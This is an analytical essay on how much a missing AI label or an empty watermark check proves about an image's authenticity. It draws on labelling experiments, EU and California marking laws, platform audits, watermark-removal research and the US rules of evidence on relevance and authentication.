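The ability to tell true claims from false ones was measured as z(H) − z(FA), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, FA is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. The average was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups with labels. For a person with no leaning towards "true" or "false", that is a fall from about 59% correct to 58%. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.046), so the evidence that people rely on labels is stronger than the evidence that labels make them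 worse overall at telling true claims from false ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people in a labelled feed are more likely to believe false claims that come with unlabelled AI images. Results from their third group only partly support this. That group did worse on false claims with AI images than people who saw every AI image labelled, but two of the six images lacked the warning label. The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from the missing warnings and how much from extra trust in unlabelled images.

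The researchers offer two explanations for the added belief in false claims with human-made images. People may assume that the platform labels all false content, and so take a missing label as a sign that a claim is true. Or the labels may draw attention to AI, so that people infer nothing from a missing label but stop looking for older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. Telling people what a label covers should correct the first error but might do little for the second. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, describes unlabelled content in general as more readily believed. That is broader than the survey result, which showed no clear gain in belief for true claims.

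Participants relied on the labels even though many doubted that they were complete. Of those who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had the impression that some AI images lacked one, nearly as many as the 72% in the group where some did. The question was leading, but the answers suggest that people use labels even when they believe some are missing. Three-quarters wanted such labels on real platforms. In five earlier focus groups, with 18 people in total, one participant praised labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". A few others worried that users would rely too heavily on whether an image had a label.

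The survey used a mock feed and participants from a paid online panel. The researchers wrote the captions for the true claims with AI images because they could not find enough real ones. They measured the drop in belief in true claims using these captions, and the rise in belief in false claims with human-made images using posts from fact-checking sites.

### What people do with a detector's verdict

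Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, tested a situation similar to uploading a picture to a checker, where a person gets an explicit answer, unlike someone who scrolls past an unlabelled post. They showed 292 people in the UK ten images each, half of them AI-generated, for ten seconds per image. Participants decided whether each image was AI-generated and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the verdict of Hive Moderation, a commercial detector that gives the percentage likelihood that an image is AI-generated, and could change their answer. Hive's verdict was correct for every image in the study, but participants saw a reminder that such tools are not 100% accurate.

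Participants changed their answers for 41% of realistic-looking images and 34% of less realistic ones. In the researchers' regression, high realism raised the odds of a change by 46%, and each extra point of confidence lowered the odds by 18%. A participant who rated their confidence at 3 therefore had about 1.8 times the odds of changing their answer as one who rated it at 6.

Farooq and de Vreese read this as a sign that uncertain people defer to the tool. Some of the pattern may instead arise because the verdict was always right and some participants had more wrong answers to correct. People misjudged realistic AI images more often, and unsure people were probably wrong more often too. The regression does not separate people whose answers the verdict contradicted from those whose answers it confirmed.

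For half of the images, the correct verdict was "not AI-generated", which is the closest any of these studies comes to a negative check. The analysis pools those verdicts with the "AI-generated" ones, so it doesn't show whether people accept both equally readily. The instructions also equated "authentic" with "not AI-generated", although the researchers had chosen disinformation for the non-AI images too.

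Hive also looks for traces of synthesis rather than a watermark. Farooq and de Vreese warn that someone could call a fake authentic because a detector failed to flag it. Someone could use a failed search for a watermark in the same way, and it is easier to produce.

### Why the results differ

The four label experiments that asked about unlabelled items varied in what they labelled and what they asked.

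| Study | Participants | AI images with a label | Question | Effect on unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 in Germany | Half | Did the event happen? | Up 0.019 on a 0–1 scale; not significant for AI images alone |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 | Some | Is it authentic? | Up |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Online samples | Those shown earlier | Did a person make it? | Near zero for AI images |
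| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 in the US and EU | All, or two-thirds | Is the claim true? | About three points more belief in false claims with human-made images |

The spillover is small in every study that reports its size. Where a study separates real from synthetic images, the spillover is clearer for the real ones. Perhaps people rely on the missing label when a picture looks plausible, and judge an odd-looking picture by its appearance. If so, the effect on fakes should grow as generators improve, because fewer fakes will look odd. The German and CISPA surveys both date from April 2025, so their images predate those from today's best generators.

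The medium may matter too. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found no spillover when they put AI labels on headlines, and suggest that text and images mislead people in different ways. If a headline has no AI label, readers can infer only that a person wrote it, and they know that people write false headlines. If they infer that AI did not make a picture, they will probably assume it is a photograph, which many people still treat as a record of what happened.

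The evidence on wording and coverage is thinner. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had the same direct effect in Germany, while the larger warnings in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment came with a larger spillover, so a label's visibility may matter more than its wording. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found no significant difference between the group with correct labels and the group with errors in how they judged claims with human-made images. But the group with errors also saw false labels on some of those images, so this was not a clean test of coverage. Neither team told participants what share of AI images carried a label. Without that information, an experiment can show that people respond to a missing label, but not whether they would weigh it correctly if they knew how often labels go missing.

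### People whose job is to decide

The participants in these experiments were members of the public judging posts that did not affect them. None of the experiments tested judges, jurors, editors or insurance claims handlers, and none showed participants a "not found" result from a provenance checker and asked what it proved.

The effect could well be larger in those settings. A missing label is easy to overlook in a feed, but "no watermark found" may be the only line on a results page, and the reader has usually gone looking for an answer. Someone may also be using the result to persuade the reader, such as a claimant who attaches it to a photograph of a damaged roof. Professional experience might protect against the error, but only if people find out about their mistakes, and a claims handler who pays out on a fake that passed the check may never hear that it was fake.

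Experience could also have the opposite effect, since fraud investigators may start out more suspicious than a survey panel. An inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Researchers could show the same photographs to three groups of claims handlers: one with no check result, one with the line "no watermark found", and one with that line plus an estimate of how many fakes carry a readable watermark. The difference between the first two groups would measure how much handlers read into the result. The third group would show whether handlers interpret it correctly when they know how little it can rule out.

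## How fakes come to carry no readable mark

Those claims handlers would need to know what share of fakes carry a watermark that their checker can read. That share is the product of coverage, survival and detection, so it depends on the tool that made each fake, the route the file took and the checker used. Marking laws, audits of social media platforms and laboratory tests narrow the range for each rate. They also show how little effort it can take to get an unmarked fake, which matters for typicality, the assumption that nobody set out to avoid marks.

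### Which generators mark their output

Most of the best-known image generators now attach at least one mark of AI origin. Google and OpenAI put both a SynthID watermark and signed metadata in their images, and Adobe and Microsoft attach Content Credentials. Meta AI writes a standard label into the image file's header, using a field devised by IPTC, the news industry's standards body, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. That label is unsigned, so anyone can change or delete it without leaving a trace. Meta also develops its own watermarks, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta and Google among the companies that watermark images at platform scale.

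Fake text is less likely than fakes in other media to carry a readable mark. Even when a company watermarks its chatbot's text, its detector may miss the mark, as OpenAI's does for more than half of marked Romanian passages.

Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found that only 38% of the image generators they examined watermarked their output adequately, and that 18% used labelling of the Content Credentials kind. A little-used app counted the same as ChatGPT in these figures, so the share of all AI pictures with a mark was probably well above 38%. But someone who wants an unmarked picture can use any of the other 62% of generators.

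### What the law requires of generators, platforms and cameras

That survey predates the EU's marking duty, which should have raised coverage. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format as artificially generated or manipulated (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Systems that came to market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, but a new Article 111(4), added by an amending regulation (EUR-Lex), gave older systems until 2 December 2026. An older generator could therefore produce unmarked images in October 2026 without breaching the Act, and those images will circulate for years.

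The voluntary code of practice is weaker evidence of coverage than its long list of signatories suggests. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents the code as practical steps towards meeting the Act's duties. According to the amending regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can impose fines, plus periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to obey an order.

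California's duties all come from the California AI Transparency Act, which legislators have amended repeatedly, most recently through two bills that became law on 30 September 2026. SB 1000, in the text that CalMatters (2026) publishes, took effect at once. It extended the state's marking duty, which had applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users, to small apps. It also dropped a duty to offer users a visible label. Providers must instead put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, as far as is technically feasible, that identifies the company, the system and version, and the time of creation. The duty does not cover text.

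| Who | Duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU: generators new to the market from 2 August 2026 | Mark audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: generators already on the market | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| California: makers of public generators | Hide a mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free checker | 2 August 2026; smaller makers from 30 September 2026 |
| California: sites offering models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that places no marks | 1 January 2027 |
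| California: platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect and display provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| California: makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed provenance data by default in devices first produced for sale from 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

The platform duties come from AB 2713, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). The duties on cameras and download sites come from an earlier amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

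SB 1000 exempts minor changes such as cropping, sharpening, colour correction and noise removal. This should help owners of genuine photographs, because lightly retouching a picture with an AI tool need not leave a mark that makes it look synthetic. The exemption keeps the false-alarm rate f low in the formula for a negative check. The act also exempts video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, assistive technology. A company that falsely claims the assistive exemption risks a penalty of $50,000 a day, ten times the usual amount.

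### Models that people run themselves

Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it with software of their choice. The marking step is often a separate part of that software, and the user can leave it out. Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used downloadable image model, comes with a watermarker. Nemecek and colleagues switched it off before generating their test images so that the images would contain only the watermark they were studying, and a forger could switch it off just as easily.

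California's rule for download sites is the only duty in the table aimed directly at this gap. It does not cover copies that people already have, and it applies to a site only if the site knows that a system places no marks. The wording also leaves unclear whether a system complies if it marks by default but lets users turn the mark off. SB 1000 also sets a deadline for providers. When a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered a system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to either end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to report back. But the act does not oblige providers to monitor licensees, and this rule does not cover an anonymous person with a downloaded copy, because that person is not identifiable.

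An AI assistant can also produce a picture without an image generator, by writing code or a graphics description that an ordinary program draws. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animated ball that follows a curve with a label showing its speed. A video model could synthesise the clip or a program could calculate and draw it, and the two might look much alike. A watermark that the video model adds to its output will be missing from the program's version.

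Hiding a mark in the code that draws an image doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the code carries one of N equally likely hidden messages, and every version draws the same pixels. A checker that sees only the picture can then do no better than guess the message, with a one in N chance of being right. A mark that changes visible details, such as the colours the code emits, could still be readable. Gao and colleagues' argument shows that fakes can lose a mark this way, but they report no experiments and so don't show how many do. The problem probably matters more for documents than for photographs, since a program can draw a convincing invoice or bank statement far more easily than a convincing photo of a storm.

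### What platforms do to marks

The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a digital marker to eight large social media platforms. All eight removed the marker, and only YouTube told viewers that the clip was synthetic, according to the version of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore adds that the video came from OpenAI's Sora and that YouTube's notice, "altered or synthetic content", appeared only when a viewer opened the description. The test used only one clip, but a platform usually processes every upload the same way, so one file is better evidence about metadata than it would be about something that varies by chance.

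Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a larger audit, from March 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. These companies mark their output, so coverage was close to 100%, and the share that each platform labelled roughly measures survival multiplied by detection. The last two columns of the table apply the formula for a negative check to that share, treating a missing label as the negative check and assuming that platforms never label authentic posts by mistake.

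| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled | Likelihood ratio of a missing label | Chance an unlabelled post is authentic, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 3.0 | 75% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 2.0 | 67% |
| TikTok | About a third | 1.5 | 60% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 1.17 | 54% |

These ratios are close to the best case, since they are calculated as if every fake came from a tool that marks its output and nobody tried to avoid a label. In an earlier audit, from October 2025, Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on the same five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). The two audits may have used different mixes of tools, images and video, so the figures don't show whether the platforms improved in between.

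Some labels were probably missing because the platform's software failed to read a mark that had reached it, not because the mark had been stripped. Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and IPTC infers that those three platforms do not check the header field Meta uses. Pinterest detected the Content Credentials in OpenAI's images but not those in Google's.

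Ordinary handling before upload also removes marks. In another test, Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop and then uploading it to a different platform was enough to remove the metadata that many services rely on for labels. Cropping had a similar effect. Indicator suggests that platforms are accepting a low detection rate for AI content. They have a reason to, since users complain when a platform labels a real photograph as AI, as Meta discovered, but few people notice a missing label.

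From January 2027, California's AB 2713 forbids large platforms to knowingly strip provenance data that follows a recognised standard, as far as is technically feasible. Its definition of a large platform includes messaging services that let users reach more than 100 people at once, which seems to fit WhatsApp. If so, WhatsApp might have to keep the phone's credential when the woman sends the roof photograph to her brother, at least where the law applies. The audits above all predate the rule, so they don't measure its effect.

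### Deliberate removal

Metadata is easy to delete. Watermarks are harder to remove, but some attacks try to degrade the hidden pattern with noise, compression or distortion, and others exploit knowledge of how a particular watermark works. The most powerful general method is regeneration, in which a generative model redraws the picture so that it looks the same to a person but no longer contains the original pixel values.

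Nemecek and colleagues review evidence that watermarks can be removed. In a watermark-removal competition at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, the winning system used regeneration to strip several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high. Zhao and colleagues have proved that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. A picture can lose an invisible mark without looking different, and a stronger mark that resists removal is more likely to show.

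These results may not apply equally to every company's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues describe practical removal attacks on open-source watermarking tools, where an attacker can study the software. An attacker trying to remove SynthID has less to study, because Google does not publish its decoder. But a public checker lets that attacker find out whether an attempt has worked before anyone else sees the picture. SB 1000 requires providers to offer such a checker to the public. It allows them to restrict access where there is a demonstrable risk of misuse, and limiting repeated uploads of near-identical pictures would be a sensible way to do so.

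In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found publicly available detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of them. This counts tools and does not give a survival rate for images, but it suggests that defeating a deployed detector does not require a research laboratory.

Watermark detection has done better against unsophisticated removal. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave Google's Gemini five Gemini images with the watermark removed, and Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. The removal probably affected only the visible logo and left the hidden SynthID pattern in place. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why a forger who relies on a quick clean-up may still fail.

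Researchers have also transplanted watermarks from one image to another, which would let someone put an AI-origin mark on a genuine photograph. Such forgeries would raise f, the false-alarm rate, and would help a politician who wanted to dismiss a real picture as synthetic.

### How well combined signals last

The usual response to these losses is to use several signals, so that one can stand in for another. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, concedes in *Durable Content Credentials* that metadata, watermarks and fingerprints are each too weak alone. It recommends durable credentials, which use a watermark and a fingerprint to recover a lost record.

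How much this improves survival depends on how the software combines the signals. Suppose a watermark survives in 90% of copies, a fingerprint matches in 80%, and the two fail independently. If the software requires the watermark to find the record and the fingerprint to confirm it, it recovers the record for 72% of copies, fewer than with the watermark alone. If it accepts either signal, it recovers the record for 98%, but a watermark copied from another picture could then attach the wrong record. In practice, the two signals will tend to fail together, because a severe crop damages both.

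A search of the generator's fingerprint database may find the original picture even after a regeneration attack has removed the watermark, because the attack is designed to leave the picture looking the same and fingerprints are designed to match pictures that look the same. This works only if the company made a fingerprint of the original and still has it.

The best image watermarks survive ordinary handling well enough that they barely need a backup. Nemecek and colleagues tested Meta's Pixel Seal, which hides 256 bits in each picture, on 500 images. They compressed the images, cropped and re-enlarged them, and imitated the damage from a screenshot and a round of sharing, which gave 1,500 altered copies. Their detector reports a watermark when it reads at least 192 of the 256 bits (75%) correctly. An unmarked image would score about 128 by chance, and the worst altered copy scored about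 231. This result and Google's finding that SynthID survives common edits in more than 99% of images suggest that ordinary handling is mostly a problem for metadata and weaker watermarks.

The threshold in that test was also stricter than necessary. If each bit of an unmarked image is an independent coin toss, a score of 192 is eight standard deviations above chance, so false alarms would almost never happen. A threshold of 166 would still be nearly five standard deviations above chance. It would limit false alarms to about one in a million unmarked images and let the detector find marks in much more badly damaged copies.

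Some people have good reason to decline a durable credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative notes that a photojournalist concerned with privacy may not want to store anything about a picture on a server, and would instead keep the record attached to the file until it reaches the publisher. If that record is lost, nobody can recover it. Durable credentials also can't help when nobody made a record in the first place.

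### Checkers that read one maker's marks

Even if a mark survives, an observer's checker may not be able to read it. California's law will add more checkers without making them compatible. Under SB 1000, each provider's free tool has to assess only whether that provider's own system made or altered an item. A provider may instead send users to another company's tool that can read its marks, so the law allows a shared checker but doesn't require one.

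Someone who wanted to check for every company's mark would have to run each detector in turn, and Indicator's count of six detectors among thirteen companies implies that more than half of the companies have none. EBU Spotlight, a verification service from the European Broadcasting Union, surveyed several of the existing tools, including TikTok's, which was then in preview. TikTok's tool looks for both Content Credentials and invisible watermarks, but the company warns that it may miss content from TikTok's own platforms if the metadata is gone, the watermark has degraded or the content predates the marks. The tool also accepts images only up to 20 megabytes and videos only up to 100, so a long video may not get checked.

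Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture or video is real. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT disclosed only 2.5% of the time that it could not detect AI-generated content, Gemini 10% and Grok 13%. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Grok's owner xAI claimed that its chatbot could recognise even its own company's output. OpenAI has since opened a separate checker. A chatbot's opinion that a picture looks real is not a negative check, because the chatbot may not have searched for a mark. The likelihood ratio of that opinion depends on how well the chatbot can tell fakes from real pictures.

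### A valid record with one field missing

A fake can also pass a check even when the software finds a provenance signal. C2PA's standard for signed records does not require the signer to declare that AI made the picture. An AI image can therefore carry a valid record that mentions only an edit in a photo program, while its pixels carry a watermark that identifies it as synthetic. Nemecek and colleagues showed how this happens and call the conflict an "Integrity Clash".

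To produce examples, researchers gave the same watermarked images two different records. One accurately declared that a generative model had created the picture. The other described an edit and left out the field that states the type of source. They submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public website that displays signed records. When the image had no record, the site found no credential. When it had the accurate record, the site identified it as AI-generated. When it had the incomplete record, the site presented it as human-edited and did not mention AI. The site could not check for the watermark.

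The site displayed one warning, that it didn't recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed the records with their own certificate. They argue that a certificate from an approved product would remove the warning, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A validator that requires issuers to be on the C2PA Trust List would have rejected their forgeries, and a forger would need access to a signing product on the list to pass it.

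The same contradiction can arise without dishonesty. Suppose the neighbour's fake picture of the roof comes from a generator that adds a watermark and a signed record. WhatsApp strips the record. A friend who thinks the picture is genuine then crops it in a program that signs its work, and the program truthfully records the crop. C2PA's specification does not require the program to look for a watermark before signing. The picture now has a valid record from a respectable product, with no mention of AI.

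Nemecek and colleagues propose a check that compares the record with the watermark. In their test, it correctly sorted all 3,500 images, which were versions of 500 synthetic pictures.

| Signed record | AI watermark | Verdict of the joint check | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | No signal | 500 |
| None | Found | Evidence of AI, no record | 500 |
| Valid, declares AI | Found | Consistent, AI-made | 500 |
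| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | Contradiction | 2,000 |
| Valid | Not found | "Authenticated Content" | 0 |

Of the 2,000 contradictory images, the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot 1,500. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the check is a simple rule and the watermark survived every alteration. With 500 distinct pictures and no errors, the true error rate for this watermark and this kind of handling could still be as high as about 0.6%. The researchers controlled both the signing and the detection, and they tested no genuine photographs, so the result does not show how often the check would wrongly flag a picture by an honest photographer who had used an AI retouching tool.

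The experiment did not cover the last row of the table, which matters most for the inference from silence. The joint check labels any image with a valid record and no detectable watermark "Authenticated Content", whatever the record contains. An AI picture with an incomplete record would get that label if the detector couldn't read its maker's watermark or if someone had removed the watermark. Even a picture whose record openly declares AI would get it if the picture had no readable watermark. Reading the record first would easily fix the rule for openly declared pictures, but for the others the rule would still infer authenticity from silence. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that if a watermark is too weak to detect, nothing would contradict the misleading record, and that this failure is arguably more dangerous than the contradiction they set out to catch.

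The check is still worth running because it catches more of the fakes that keep their watermark. Google's and OpenAI's checkers already look for both watermarks and credentials, so comparing the two results would take little extra work when both refer to marks the checker can read.

### Putting numbers into the formula

Rough ranges from these findings can replace the illustrative inputs in the formula (1 − f) / (1 − c·s·d). The table again uses an f close to 0 and even starting odds.

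| Situation | Coverage (c) | Survival × detection (s·d) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the item is authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A social media post has no AI label | 0.38–0.9 | 0.14–0.67 | 1.06–2.5 | 51–72% |
| One company's checker finds nothing in an image file | 0.38–0.9 | 0.18–0.5 | 1.07–1.8 | 52–64% |
| Every available company checker finds nothing | 0.38–0.9 | 0.41–0.89 | 1.19–5.0 | 54–83% |
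| The maker deliberately avoided marks | 0–0.05 | Up to 1 | 1–1.05 | 50–51% |

The low figure for coverage is the share of surveyed image generators with adequate watermarking, although this share counts systems rather than their output and predates the EU duty. The high figure, 0.9, is a judgement about a market in which the law binds nearly every commercial generator but some people still run models at home. For social media posts, the range for survival × detection runs from Instagram's labelling rate to LinkedIn's.

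The figures for checkers involve more guesswork. They are based on an assumed watermark survival rate of 90% to 99%, which fits the tests of ordinary handling. A single company's checker might read between a fifth and a half of the marks in circulation, depending on how popular that company's generators are. For all checkers combined, the low end is based on the assumption that marks are spread evenly among Indicator's thirteen companies, six of which have a detector. The high end is based on the assumption that those six companies make nearly all the popular generators.

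The upper ends of these ranges also depend on most fakers not trying to avoid marks. If one fake in four came from someone who did, and c·s·d for those fakes were 0.02, the best case for a user who ran every checker would fall from 5.0 to 2.5. The chance that an unmarked image is authentic would fall from 83% to 72%.

Compatible checkers would narrow the gap between the second and third rows, and California's platform rule could raise the figures in the first. Neither would change the last row much, because a fake made with an unmarked model never had a mark. A claims handler with a specific reason to doubt a photograph should therefore use the last row, where an empty result shifts a 50% probability by about one percentage point at most.

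## What evidence law lets silence prove

A result that moves a probability from 50% to 51% is weak evidence, but an American court could still find it relevant. Suppose the woman with the storm-damaged roof sues her insurer, which suspects that an AI system made her photograph. Her lawyer offers a printout from a checker that found no AI mark as evidence that the photograph is genuine. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern federal trials and which many states have largely copied, contain nothing specific to watermarks, so the judge would apply the general rules on relevance, misleading evidence and authentication. Judges have long experience with other arguments from silence, such as those based on a missing ledger entry or a witness who heard no train whistle.

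### Whether the printout is relevant

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets this test. The rough estimates for a single company's checker ranged from 1.07 to 1.8, so the printout would normally be relevant.

The value of an empty result depends on which fact the parties dispute. If the insurer argues that an AI system generated the picture, an empty result is slight evidence against that. If the insurer accepts that a phone took the picture but argues that the claimant pried off the shingles herself, an empty result is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the judge should exclude the printout of the result as irrelevant. A lawyer has to name the fact that the printout is meant to prove, which makes it harder in court than in conversation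 to treat "no AI mark" as meaning "authentic".

The relevance of one fact can also depend on another, which lawyers call conditional relevance. *My Old Friend, "Conditional Relevance," May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes an example from the drafters' 1972 notes, in which a letter that appears to come from someone cannot prove an admission by that person unless he or she wrote or authorised it. Under Rule 104(b), the party offering such evidence must introduce enough proof for a jury to find that the other fact exists. The printout seems to fit this rule, because it bears on the photograph's origin only if a fake would have had some chance of carrying a mark that this checker reads. A judge could therefore require proof of that before the jury sees the result.

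### How little it takes to admit a photograph

The party offering the photograph must authenticate the photograph itself, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901(a) requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding". In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Capra, a law professor and the reporter (chief drafter) for the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, calls this a mild standard that favours admission. The judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find it more likely than not that the photograph is genuine. The Supreme Court held in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) that judges apply this test under Rule 104(b), which sets the same standard.

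The woman can meet that standard by testifying that she took the picture and that it shows her roof the morning after the storm. Rule 901(b) lists other methods, including an item's distinctive features considered with the circumstances, and a proponent may combine several. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which the victim's recognition of her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo was enough to admit a video, although police never found the device that recorded it.

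A proponent rarely needs a check that finds no watermark to get an item admitted. The check would also be a poor foundation by itself, because it doesn't show whose roof is in the picture or when somebody took it. The proponent's lawyer would have to authenticate the printout too. Rule 901(b)(9) allows this with evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". A checker may accurately report whether its maker's watermark is in the file and still be a poor guide to whether AI made the picture.

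Capra adds that the foundation must be evidence that the jury may hear. If the lawyer used the checker's help page to explain what an empty result means, the insurer could object that the page is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. Someone who knows the system might have to testify instead.

### The proposed changes to Rule 104

In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that Capra drafts for, voted unanimously to recommend two amendments to Rule 104 for public comment. One would add the Supreme Court's standard from *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) to Rule 104(a). Unless another rule provides otherwise, the proponent would have to prove any fact on which admissibility depends by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The other would drop conditional relevance from Rule 104(b),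 on the ground that nearly all relevance depends on some further fact. The proponent of any evidence would instead have to show that a jury could reasonably find that it meets Rule 401.

Neither amendment would make photographs harder to admit. The Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) lists Rule 901 among the rules that keep a lower standard of proof. According to the draft note, the jury is ordinarily in as good a position as the judge to determine such facts, and there is little or no risk of misleading it.

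The change to Rule 104(b) would matter more for the printout, because it would let a judge rely on "common knowledge and experience" instead of proof when deciding relevance. If people commonly believe that AI pictures carry watermarks, a judge who believes it too might see no need for evidence of how many do.

An example in the draft note supports a stricter approach. In a trial over an explosion, a lawyer asks a witness whether the defendant stored a certain fertiliser. In a farming area, the judge would probably allow the question because jurors would probably know that the fertiliser is dangerous. In a city, the judge would probably want evidence of the danger first. Few jurors anywhere know what share of AI generators add marks that a given checker can read, so a careful judge would require evidence of that share before allowing the printout.

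The public may comment until 15 February 2027, and the amendments cannot take effect before 1 December 2028. States with their own versions of the rule would not have to adopt the amendments. Berman points out that Maryland's rule resembles the current federal text.

### What a jury might make of it

The proponent doesn't need the printout to get the photograph admitted, so its main use is to persuade the jury. Capra describes a worry about a "CSI effect", in which jurors who have heard of deepfakes expect anyone offering a video to use sophisticated technology to prove it is real. A printout that reads "no AI watermark found" looks like that kind of proof and costs nothing to produce.

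Suppose the roof case depends on whether the photograph is genuine, and the other evidence leaves the jurors 40% sure that it is. A printout with a likelihood ratio of 1.29, the figure from the first illustration of the formula, should raise that to 46%, and the woman should lose. If the jurors treated the ratio as 7, they would reach 82% and find for her.

Capra argues that authenticity can be left to jurors because an item they find inauthentic drops out of the case and so does no real damage. This assumes that jurors can tell which items are inauthentic. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance overall. On images and audio they did no better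 than chance, and they accepted synthetic items as genuine too readily. Legal training gave no advantage, and participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

Jurors at a trial also hear witnesses and cross-examination, which may help them. But people who cannot judge a picture by eye have more reason to rely on a printout. The study's participants too readily accepted fake images and audio as genuine, and giving a printout too much weight would make that error worse. With video and text, they too readily dismissed genuine items, so the two errors might partly cancel. The study also complicates the draft note's assumption that jurors are in as good a position as the judge, which may hold, but only because judges are no better at spotting fakes.

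Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude the printout if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its probative value. The printout has little probative value, and jurors could easily overestimate it. Correcting them would take testimony about coverage, survival and detection rates. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may consider the other available evidence when assessing an item's probative value. If the woman still has the original file, with the phone's signature intact, that file is much better evidence than a checker's failure to find anything in a copy.

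However, the word "substantially" tilts Rule 403 towards admission, and weak evidence can matter in a close case. The printout could properly move jurors from 45% sure to 51%, which is enough to decide a civil suit. A judge could also admit the printout with a warning. In the notes to a separate draft rule on AI output, the Advisory Committee suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. But such a general warning would not tell jurors how often a fake passes the check, so exclusion seems better unless a witness can give them some idea of that rate.

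Courts already restrict unsupported claims about fakery. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge set aside a judgment for the defence after its lawyer argued without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The Advisory Committee cites both cases as protection against the liar's dividend. The same principle should stop a lawyer from telling jurors that AI pictures carry watermarks and that this one has none, without evidence for the general claim.

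Evidence law should also limit the opposite error, treating a missing credential as proof that media is fake. *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), Starling Lab's account of a talk by the Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, raises the possibility that lawyers will prime jurors to distrust images without Content Credentials. Pfefferkorn worries that this would hurt people who cannot afford a $9,000 camera that signs its pictures, and who may already find it harder to be believed. Phones such as the Pixel 10 now sign photographs too, so the cost is falling, but older phones will remain in use for years. A lawyer who wants jurors to treat a missing credential as evidence against a photograph should first have to show that the device could have produced one.

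### The witness who heard no whistle

Nineteenth-century courts often faced arguments from silence in lawsuits over accidents at railway crossings. The crew would testify that they had blown the whistle or rung the bell, and an injured traveller or a bystander would testify to having heard nothing. Lawyers call the latter negative testimony. In *Stitt v. Huidekoper* (1873), the US Supreme Court explained that courts usually prefer a witness who says that something happened, because people can forget an event but cannot remember one that never took place. New York's highest court set a stricter test in *Culhane v. New York Central* (1875). If credible witnesses swore that a bell had rung, testimony from others who had not heard it could send the case to the jury only if they had been watching and listening for it.

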